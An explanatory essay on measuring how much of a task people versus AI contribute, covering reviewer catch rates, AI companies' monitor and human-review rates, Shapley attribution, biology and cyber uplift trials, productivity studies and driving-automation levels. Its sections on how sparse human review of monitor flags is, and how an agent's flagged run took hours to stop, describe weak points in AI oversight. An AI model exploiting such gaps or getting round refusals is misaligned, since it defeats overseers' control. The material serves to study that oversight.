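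A review can be short enough to prove that nobody read the proposal, but a long review doesn't prove that anyone did, because the reviewer may have spent the time on something else, such as a phone call. In Anthropic's example from the espionage campaign, the operator took two to ten minutes at the approval step before exploitation, which was long enough to read at least some of the proposal.

The number of requests also affects how much attention each gets. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that the second can be less safe because the reviewer tires. If the reviewer has an hour a day, the first system leaves twelve minutes for each action and the second about seven seconds. The results come from modelling and weren't tested with human reviewers, so they don't show what the best number is. But they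 are a good reason to report requests per reviewer alongside the number of gates.

Another common check is the override rate, the share of proposals that people reject or change. Let $e$ be the fraction of the agent's proposals that are flawed, $c$ the fraction of flawed proposals that the reviewer catches and $f$ the fraction of good ones that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Then

$$\text{override rate}=e\,c+(1-e)\,f$$

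Suppose reviewers never reject good proposals. If 2% of proposals are flawed and the reviewer catches 90% of them, the override rate is 1.8%. It is also 1.8% if 20% are flawed and the reviewer catches 9% of those. The second reviewer lets through 91 times as many flawed proposals, but we can't distinguish the two reviewers by their override rates.

A high override rate isn't necessarily good either. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts in prescribing systems. Doctors overrode some alerts because they rightly judged them useless, and others out of habit.

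### Testing reviewers with seeded flaws

An evaluator wants to know $c$, the catch rate, but it is hard to measure in ordinary work because nobody knows how many flaws the reviewers missed. The evaluator can instead add flawed proposals on purpose, without telling the reviewers which they are, and count how many they catch. At the cheesemaker's, someone could occasionally submit a list of batches that omits a contaminated one, and withdraw the list before it took effect if the manager approved it.

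Other industries already test their workers with cases whose answers are known in advance. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds to see how often the screeners notice them. American clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside patients' samples or face sanctions, and only the testers know the test samples' results beforehand.

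The airport test is closer to an approval gate, because a screener has to pick a rare threat out of a stream of harmless bags, while the laboratory test checks whether a whole process gets the right answer. An AI developer would probably want both kinds of test, one for the person at the gate and one for the entire chain of automated monitors and human reviewers.

Pistillo and colleagues propose seeding flaws across all of the agents' activity and measuring the share that the whole chain of monitors and people misses. If the monitors flag 90% of the flaws and reviewers recognise 80% of those flagged, the chain catches 72%. Even perfect reviewers could raise this only to 90%, because they never see the flaws that the monitors miss. For decisions that a company reserves for people, Pistillo and colleagues suggest seeding flawed proposals and measuring the share that people override.

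A reviewer who rejects everything catches every flaw, so the evaluator should report the catch rate together with how many good proposals the reviewer turned down. The catch rate is also imprecise when few flaws are seeded. If the manager catches 12 out of 20, the catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. To show with 95% confidence that reviewers miss fewer than 5% of flaws, the evaluator would need to seed about 60 and find that none were missed.

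The catch rate applies only to flaws like the seeded ones. A manager who notices missing batches in a test may still miss a subtly wrong laboratory result. Reviewers may also become more careful if they suspect a test, so such tests plausibly overstate real-world detection, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge. Seeding flaws often enough to get a precise figure makes the overstatement worse, since people who keep finding flaws will look harder for the next one.

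The test also misses the kind of deference seen in the coin-flip trial, where there was no flaw to find. An organisation could measure this by picking some decisions at random and having the reviewer write down a choice before seeing the agent's proposal. If reviewers who choose first agree with the agent 60% of the time and those who see the proposal first agree 90% of the time, the proposal accounts for 30 percentage points of the agreement.

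The catch rate should be reported separately, next to the human share. A fair summary of the recall would be that people made four decisions carrying 71% of the weight, two of them by approving the agent's proposals, and that the manager caught 12 of 20 seeded flaws. Multiplying the weight of the two approvals by the 60% catch rate would give a human share of 57%, but that figure would depend on how difficult the seeded flaws were. An easier test would raise it without any change in the work.

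### What AI companies disclose about human review

There is little public information on how well people at AI companies review agents' work. Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research collected what was available by November 2026. Automated monitors do most of the safety review. At Anthropic they flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, after automated filtering and summarising. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, people read at most about 0.0001% of all transcripts. OpenAI's reports imply that its monitors escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions for review.

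These figures cover only dedicated safety review, and Anthropic's cover only its most-used internal platform. An engineer who asks an agent for code may well read it before using it, but the figures don't include that reading. They are therefore a poor estimate of the human share of all review, though a fair indication of how much depends on the monitors choosing the right 50 transcripts.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a catch rate for its human reviewers. Anthropic wrote that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Apollo has tested both companies' automated monitors with deliberately planted failures. Apollo has a professional interest in more such testing, but it has identified a real gap in testing.

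Much of this review also happens after the agent has acted, so it shouldn't count as approval. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A sudden increase in flags would make such delays longer. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that all needed human review and reviewers kept to 50 a week, the work would take almost two years.

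According to Pistillo and colleagues, people still make the highest-level decisions, such as setting overall research directions and choosing whether to take consequential steps like deploying a model. The companies haven't made clear which of these decisions they will always reserve for humans. Anthropic has said that it is considering mandatory human approval for "certain decisions", without naming them. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish a list of reserved decisions and report whenever an agent makes one of them anyway. The list would also give outsiders a fixed set of decisions to weight, instead of one that each company draws up after the fact.

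### The legal test of meaningful involvement

What counts as a human decision has been a question in data-protection law for some years. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as refusal of a loan. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, but still requires safeguards. For contracts and consent, these include the right to ask for human intervention and to contest the decision.

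Under guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation can't avoid the rule by having an employee sign every decision as a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered what determined the outcome, not only who took the last step. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that predicted whether people would repay, and banks used them to decide on loans. SCHUFA argued that only the banks made decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. An evaluator who applied the same reasoning to the coin-flip trial would count the agent's recommendations as decisions, though Article 22 wouldn't apply because the trial involved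 no decision about an individual.

The UK rewrote its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision resulted from profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act also loosened the restrictions on such decisions, except where they rely on especially sensitive data, but organisations must still offer safeguards, including human intervention. In its guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, asks for active rather than token review. Reviewers should be able to go against the system's recommendation, and should weigh it against all the available data and any additional factors.

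None of these rules sets a percentage. A company where people make 71% of the decisions by weight could break them by refusing loans automatically, while one where people make 5% could comply if a competent employee really considers each refusal. Showing that employees do this takes much the same evidence an evaluator would want: who the reviewers are, what they see, how long they take and how often they catch a bad recommendation. An Amsterdam appeal court asked for this kind of evidence in 2023, when drivers challenged Uber's deactivation of their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that it hadn't shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic.

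## Estimating what each party adds

Counts, hours and weighted decisions describe an operation that took place, but they don't show whether it would have worked without the AI or without the person. To find that out, an evaluator has to compare it with versions of the operation without one or the other, most of which never happened.

### Four success rates

Suppose a homeowner wants to build an extension and uses an AI system to prepare the planning application. The operation succeeds if the council approves the first version. The comparison needs four success rates, which are invented here:

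| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without the homeowner | 0% | 10% |
| With the homeowner | 20% | 80% |

Without either party, there is no application. The homeowner alone gets approval one time in five. The AI alone, given only the address and a one-line request, gets it one time in ten. Together they get approval four times in five.

Removing the homeowner lowers the result by 70 percentage points (80 − 10), and removing the AI lowers it by 60 (80 − 20). These losses add up to 130 points, more than the 80 there are to divide, because both include the 50-point gain from working together (80 − 20 − 10). Neither party can produce that gain alone, so removing either one loses all of it.

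The top-left cell can be above zero. If an ordinary form-filling program could have got approval 5% of the time, only 75 points would be left to divide between the homeowner and the AI. Mitrokotsa objected to Anthropic's espionage figure on the grounds that existing scripts could achieve similar efficiencies, which amounts to claiming that this cell was well above zero.

### Dividing the joint gain

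The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such a total in 1953. The parties join one at a time, and each gets credit for the improvement it brings. If the homeowner joins first, the homeowner brings 20 points and the AI then brings 60. If the AI joins first, it brings 10 and the homeowner brings 70. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders. With $V_0$ for the result with neither party, and $V$, $V_H$ and $V_A$ for both, people alone and AI alone,

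$$\text{human}=\frac{(V_H-V_0)+(V-V_A)}{2}=\frac{20+70}{2}=45$$

$$\text{AI}=\frac{(V_A-V_0)+(V-V_H)}{2}=\frac{10+60}{2}=35$$

The human share is therefore 45 out of 80, or 56%.

Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The credits add up to the total, so the shares come to 100%. Parties that always add the same amount get the same credit. A party that never adds anything gets none. If an evaluator adds the scores of two operations together, each party's credit for the combined score is the sum of its credits for the two operations. An evaluator who accepts these conditions has no room to adjust the shares afterwards.

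But the conditions are a choice. With two parties, Shapley's rule gives each one its solo result plus half the joint gain, and other people might divide the joint gain differently:

| Who gets the 50 joint points | Homeowner | AI | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the AI | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| Half each (Shapley) | 45 | 35 | 56% |
| In proportion to solo results | 53 | 27 | 67% |
| All to the homeowner | 70 | 10 | 88% |

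Someone who sees the AI as a tool might prefer the last row, and someone who takes the homeowner's usual 20% for granted might prefer the first. Measurement can't show which row is right, just as it can't show how many of a field's square metres come from its length and how many from its width.

The result also depends on who counts as a party. If an operation fails without the person and fails without the AI, each gets half the credit. If the human side is two people and both are needed, each of the three parties gets a third, and the human share rises to 67% even though the work is the same.

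Shapley's rule is reasonable when people have to split something, such as a fee. For most other purposes, the four success rates are more useful because they show how badly each party does alone.

### How to fill the cells

A randomised trial can fill both of the homeowner's cells. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, so the two groups are alike on average and a large difference in their results is probably due to the AI. The result applies to the participants, models and time limit in the trial. A volunteer with a free afternoon may give up where a determined attacker would continue for months. Participants also know which group they are in, which may affect how hard they try, and the models may be out of date by the time the results are published.

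Without random assignment, groups that use AI and groups that don't may differ for other reasons. The security training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents in a three-day hacking competition with 958 that didn't. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports that experienced teams gained a lot from AI and weaker teams did not do so well. Teams that take the trouble to set up agents may be keener or better organised than other teams of the same standard, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with AI.

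Ablation means taking one part out of a working system and running it again. It is the easiest way to fill the "AI alone" cell, but it can bias the result in either direction. The result may be too low because an agent designed to ask for help can get stuck when nobody answers, even if a slightly different design would have let it continue. It may be too high because researchers often tidy the files and write a clear goal beforehand, and the "AI alone" result includes that human work. If removing the homeowner also removes the request, the AI alone scores 0% and the Shapley credits become 50 and 30.

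Estimating what people would achieve without the AI is hard because someone has to decide what they would use in its place. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* compares current AI help with the systems that were publicly available in January 2023. One commenter pointed out that companies now use AI systems to generate and grade training data, so the current way of building models might not work at all without them. The author replied that the definition covers only work that employees might otherwise do. This restriction is sensible, but it leaves out some of what AI contributes.

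An expert estimate is often the only option for an operation that is already over. For example, nobody can rerun the espionage campaign without Claude. Experts who know that an operation succeeded may overestimate how likely it was to succeed, and people tend to misjudge how much AI helps their own work. Asking experts for a range for each cell is better than asking for one overall share. If they think the homeowner alone would succeed between 10% and 40% of the time, and agree on the other cells, the Shapley human share is between 50% and 69%.

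### How much skill the person needs

An analyst who wants to know whether beginners can now do an expert's work needs a different comparison. Counterfactual skill is the skill a person would need to get the same result without the AI. If $P_0(s)$ is the success rate of somebody with skill $s$ working without AI, and $P_1(s)$ is their success rate with it, the counterfactual skill $s^*$ satisfies

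$$P_0(s^*)=P_1(s)$$

More invented figures for the planning application show how this works:

| Years of practice | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 10 | 80% | 90% |
| 20 | 90% | 93% |

The homeowner with the AI does as well as an architect with ten years' practice does without it, so the counterfactual skill is ten years. The table also shows how skilled the remaining person has to be, which, like the counterfactual skill, can't be worked out from a count of steps. A client content with an 80% chance no longer needs anyone with experience, while one who wants 90% still needs someone with ten years' practice, down from twenty.

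*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, 2026) comes close to measuring counterfactual skill in reverse engineering, which is working out what a program does without its original code. In the study, 24 experts and 24 novices analysed software with and without AI models. AI doubled the rate at which novices understood the software and brought them to expert level, mainly by summarising what individual functions did, but experts hardly improved.

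The answer depends on which result the evaluator measures. According to a summary of the same study from EURECOM (2025), a French graduate school, people still needed expert knowledge to check the AI's answers, and AI was least useful for finding vulnerabilities because its false alarms hurt their performance. The counterfactual skill was therefore high for understanding a program, but confirming that the understanding was correct still required an expert.

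### Uplift trials in biology

Uplift trials matter most where a beginner who achieved expert results could do great harm. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR note (2026). This is an "AI alone" result on written questions, so it doesn't show whether a beginner using the model could do the laboratory work.

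Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to carry out tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The researchers published their analysis plan in advance.

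According to the trial's abstract, 5.2% of the AI group (about four of 77 people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group (about five of 76; p = 0.759). With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a meaningful effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, and a 6-point gain would nearly double the internet group's success rate.

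*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, describes a positive trend, with the AI group doing better on 16 of 17 parts of the work. Chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable to AI about once in 7,000 trials if the comparisons were independent. They aren't, because the same people did one part after another, and a few able participants in the AI group could have improved many of the results. The trend makes some benefit more likely than the completion rates suggest, but it is hard to say how much more likely.

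The effect was much clearer on biology tasks done entirely at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI models did significantly better than novices with only the internet, and also outperformed experts. Both trials can be right, because an AI model can supply the answer to a question, but in 2025 the person still had to do the laboratory work by hand.

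### Uplift trials in cybersecurity

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants varied in skill, and half of them used AI. The effect of AI on completing whole attacks was generally not statistically significant, although AI might be expected to help more with hacking because it is done entirely on a computer. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI.

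On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Most of the novices' benefit came at the start, where the AI seems to have given them enough basic knowledge or encouragement to continue. These differences alone don't show how much skill the novices would have needed to do as well without AI. To estimate that, an analyst would have to compare the success rate of novices with AI to that of technical participants without it.

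The models' safeguards probably reduced the effect. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. An attacker who knew how to get around refusals might have gained more.

RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code running newer models, with very little human guidance. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) reports that Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The human participants had been given up to eight hours.

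The two RAND studies don't belong in one four-cell table because they tested different generations of AI. People with 2025 chatbots almost never completed the harder challenges, while the 2026 agent always did, so a combined table would make it look as if adding a person makes the AI much less successful. A proper comparison would also give people the 2026 agent, and they would presumably succeed nearly every time.

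In that case, people would add almost nothing to the success rate, and the Shapley value would assign nearly all the credit to the AI. A person would still have chosen to attack, but the four cells give no credit for that choice because they all take the goal as given. That person would need little skill, since Sperisen and colleagues think anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This applies to targets without active defenders, since nobody in the challenges was trying to detect the intruder and shut it out.

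### Software developers, felt and measured

In the best-known trial of AI and productivity, developers worked more slowly with AI but thought it had made them faster. In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks done by 16 experienced open-source developers. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, but the developers thought it had saved them about 20% of their time.

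AI tools have improved so much since the trial that its measure of productivity is now mostly of historical interest. The trial is still good evidence that people can misjudge even whether the tools raise or lower productivity.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task times by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved.

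The main difficulty was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

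Leaving out a few tasks like that can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has four tasks, each of which takes 20 hours by hand. AI makes no difference to three of them and cuts the fourth to two hours, so it saves 18 hours out of 80, or 22.5%. If the developer withholds the fourth task, the trial shows no saving.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for signs of this in METR's data. The overall saving was 6%, but it was 12% for tasks that developers had predicted would go much faster with AI. This supports METR's view that the missing tasks matter, since developers were most tempted to keep back tasks of this kind. The result can't show how large the saving on the missing tasks would have been.

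Time was also harder to record than in the first trial. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so it was unclear which task the minutes belonged to.

The easy alternative is to ask people. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's trial measured a slowdown during a period that included March 2025, although it studied a different group and measured time instead of value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. METR thinks this may be because they had in mind the earlier gap between felt and measured productivity.

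### The dispute over fourfold productivity

Anthropic used a similar survey to describe how Claude Mythos Preview affected its own staff's productivity. The model's system card, the safety document published with it, reported an uplift of about four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that nobody outside the company could tell what the survey asked, how carefully people answered or how far Anthropic itself believed the result.

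The meaning of "four times" makes a large difference. Suppose an engineer with AI does work in a 40-hour week that would take 160 hours by hand. Without AI, the engineer would take four times as long to do the same work. But if only 60 of the 160 hours were for work that anyone needed, and the rest were for charts and tidying that nobody would have done by hand, the AI is worth about as much to the company as making the engineer 1.5 times as fast.

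Redwood Research prefers this second notion, which it calls serial labour acceleration. It is the factor by which employees without AI would have to speed up at everything, including meetings and thinking, for the company to be as productive as it is with AI. Hiring four times as many people would help much less than a fourfold speedup, because they would have to divide the work and coordinate. Redwood Research guessed, with low confidence, that the factor for Anthropic was about 1.55.

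Even a true fourfold acceleration wouldn't make AI progress four times as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and some progress comes from simply training larger models. If $L$ is serial labour acceleration, computing power stays the same and better algorithms account for two thirds of progress, Redwood Research's model gives

$$\text{speed of AI progress}=\tfrac{2}{3}\,L^{0.55}+\tfrac{1}{3}$$

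The exponent is uncertain, and Redwood Research considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too. The results vary accordingly:

| Serial labour acceleration | Progress, exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| 40 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 9.2 |

Anthropic had also written that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40. In this model, an acceleration of 40 would more than double progress even with the lowest exponent, though Redwood Research trusts the formula only up to about 30. With the middle exponent, about 5.3 would be enough. So either Anthropic was using a very different model or its survey wasn't measuring serial labour acceleration. The second seems more likely, and it would mean the "four" can't go into a formula like this one.

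METR had similar doubts about an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff. In a review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its coarse questions and how it framed them.

Another approach is to infer productivity from output. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code as before, a figure the company thinks overstates their productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. This conclusion depends largely on whether the new code is in fact as concise.

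### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published an outside estimate based on unusually good access. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks between August and October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

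METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the team. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most but not all of the team held this view.

The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmark results into one score for each model. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that the earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks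 than others.

Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Someone who saw only the released models could have argued that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old rate.

This compares two periods without a control group. The earlier period is an imperfect substitute for the "human alone" cell. If Anthropic was unusually slow in those months, the acceleration looks larger than it was. AI was already helping a little then, which makes its total effect look smaller than it was.

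Readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could report that it had seen, for example, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, but not what they contained. Outsiders therefore have to take the conclusion partly as METR's expert estimate. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

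Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own work. In informal polls on Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks this may be consistent with a mere doubling of overall progress. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, researchers' labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra then raises the estimate to perhaps ten because new ideas get harder to find. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.)

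The agreement between the estimates of ten and twelve is weaker than it looks. Under Redwood Research's formula, which omits the growing difficulty of finding ideas, a twelvefold acceleration means progress at 1.7 to 4.1 times the old rate. The other number comes from emoji votes, which METR treats as very loose evidence. Still, an acceleration of only 1.55 by October is hard to believe given overall progress at twice the old rate. Ryan Greenblatt, who devised the formula, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

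### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest.

The 80% is AI's share of the increase in speed, but it is easy to misread as AI's share of the research. If the old rate of progress was 1 and the new rate is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without it would be 1.2. Removing AI would therefore reduce current progress by 40%. Removing people would probably eliminate nearly all of it, since METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. If AI alone would achieve nothing, the Shapley value assigns 1.6 to people and 0.4 to AI, which makes AI's share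 of progress 20%. The same evidence therefore supports figures of 80%, 40% and 20% for AI, depending on what is being measured.

In this calculation, "people" includes everything else the company uses, though computing power should arguably be counted separately. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, considers the computing power that researchers use for experiments. If AI lets them test more ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that counting this increase separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

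A simple version uses Greenblatt's formula for algorithmic progress alone, labour$^{0.55}$ × compute$^{0.45}$. Suppose AI doubles effective labour and the company doubles its computing power for experiments:

| | Same compute | Twice the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1.00 | 1.37 |
| With AI | 1.46 | 2.00 |

Removing AI reduces the increase of 1 by 0.63, and removing the extra computing power reduces it by 0.54, so the two reductions add up to more than the whole increase. The Shapley value gives AI 55% of the increase and computing power 45%.

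The table is fair to AI if the company would have bought the extra computing power anyway. But if the company bought it only because AI gave researchers more ideas to test, removing AI would also remove the extra computing power, and the whole increase would be lost. A regulator may not need to settle this, because in the example, taking away the extra computing power loses about half of the acceleration whichever party gets the credit. Tadepalli therefore favours rules that restrict the computing power available for research.

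## Autonomy levels from driving

An autonomy level describes which duties belong to the person and which to the machine, without giving a percentage. The best-known scale is for road vehicles. SAE International, an association of engineers, first published it in 2014. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. Its six levels don't measure how well a car drives or how much of the driving it does, though people often quote them as if they did.

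The international standards body ISO publishes a technically equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). It is under review, and a new edition is being prepared. The German standards institute, DIN, lists the revision as starting in August 2023.

### How a feature gets its level

J3016 starts from the driving task, which is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. The task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not deciding whether, when and where to travel.

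Levels apply to individual features, such as motorway assistance or automated parking, so one car may have features at different levels. The level depends first on whether the system controls steering or speed on a sustained basis. If it controls neither, the feature is Level 0. Emergency braking is Level 0 because it acts only for a moment, and ordinary cruise control is Level 0 because it doesn't respond to other traffic. A system that controls either steering or speed is at least Level 1, and one that controls both is at least Level 2.

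At Levels 1 and 2 the driver has to watch the road and correct the system, while from Level 3 upwards the system monitors the road and responds to it.

Levels 3 and 4 differ in who is responsible for the fallback, which means taking over when something breaks or the car is about to leave the conditions it can handle. At Level 3 a person is responsible. They don't have to supervise, but they must respond when the system alerts them to take over. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the alert. At Level 4 the system must be able to bring the car to a safe stop without human help, for example by parking on the hard shoulder. A feature that can do this in most situations but not all is still Level 3.

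The last element is the operational design domain, meaning the operating conditions (such as roads, speeds, weather and times of day) for which the maker designed the feature. A Level 5 feature has no such limits and must work wherever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
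| 1 Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 Conditional | System | System | Person on call | Limited |
| 4 High | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 Full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

### Why a level is not a share of the driving

Suppose a florist drives a delivery van 1,000 miles a month. A Level 2 feature steers and controls the speed for 950 of those miles while the florist watches the road. The human share is about 5% if measured by miles steered and nearly 100% if measured by miles watched. The van also has a Level 4 feature that parks it without supervision. The florist uses this feature 40 times a month, for an eighth of a mile each time, so it drives only 5 of the 1,000 miles, far fewer than the Level 2 feature despite its higher level.

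A high automation level doesn't require advanced technology. SAE International points out that driverless airport shuttles have been Level 4 for decades, because they follow a fixed course behind physical barriers. A Level 3 feature that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build. In its standard, SAE therefore asks for the operating conditions alongside the level and rejects the idea that Level 4 is "better" than Level 3. It also forbids fractional levels such as 2.5, because a duty belongs either to the person or to the system.

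According to the standard, no practical set of tests could conclusively identify a feature's level, so the maker assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do. A person who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature is still officially the one expected to take over if needed. A prototype designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 during testing, even with an employee at the wheel supervising constantly.

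A level therefore describes the system's design, not what the driver did on a particular day. Feng and colleagues also define an AI agent's autonomy by its design.

### Cars with remote helpers

Many driverless cars can call on a person in an office. J3016 distinguishes two jobs this person might do. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice, while a remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time, or performs the fallback.

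In one of the standard's examples, a Level 4 car stops in front of an object that seems too big to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. Under the standard, the car performed the whole driving task. By the decision measure, though, the person made the most important decision on that stretch of road, because without it the car might have stayed there for some time.

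A driving feature that relies on a remote person for the fallback, even occasionally, is Level 3. But a remote driver may move a Level 4 car after it has brought itself to a safe stop, because the system has already completed the fallback. To classify a car with remote drivers, an evaluator therefore has to know when they take control, not just that they can.

### Critics and defenders

Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has criticised the levels for years, partly because they depend so heavily on the maker's stated intention. A company can avoid rules written for Level 3 and above by describing a system under test as Level 2, even though the person at the wheel is doing much the same job as a professional test driver. In 2022 Koopman proposed four modes for consumers instead. In "assistive" mode the person drives, in "supervised" mode the car drives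 and the person watches the road, in "automated" mode the person may look away, and in "autonomous" mode there is no human driver.

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, proposed a similar scheme in 2023 with four categories: eyes-on/hands-on, eyes-on/hands-off, eyes-off/hands-off, and no driver. These are easy to understand, but "eyes-off" doesn't specify whether the person must be ready to take over, which is the difference between Levels 3 and 4. Like J3016's levels, Mobileye's categories also need the operating conditions stated alongside them.

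Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, on law professor Bryant Walker Smith's website, keeps the SAE levels but adds descriptions of whole trips. On one kind of trip, "You will need to drive if prompted in order to maintain safety". On another, the person needs to drive if prompted, but only to reach the destination. I think this wording is the most useful of the three for the florist, because ignoring the second kind of prompt would only make the florist late.

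The standard's defenders can reply that it does not claim to measure skill or safety. It describes itself as a shared vocabulary that imposes no requirements, and it warns against concluding that a feature is unsafe because of its level. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), which SAE published for the standard's tenth anniversary, argues that the common terms helped engineers learn from one another and that the standard later focused more on human roles. For example, the 2021 revision clarified the line between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021).

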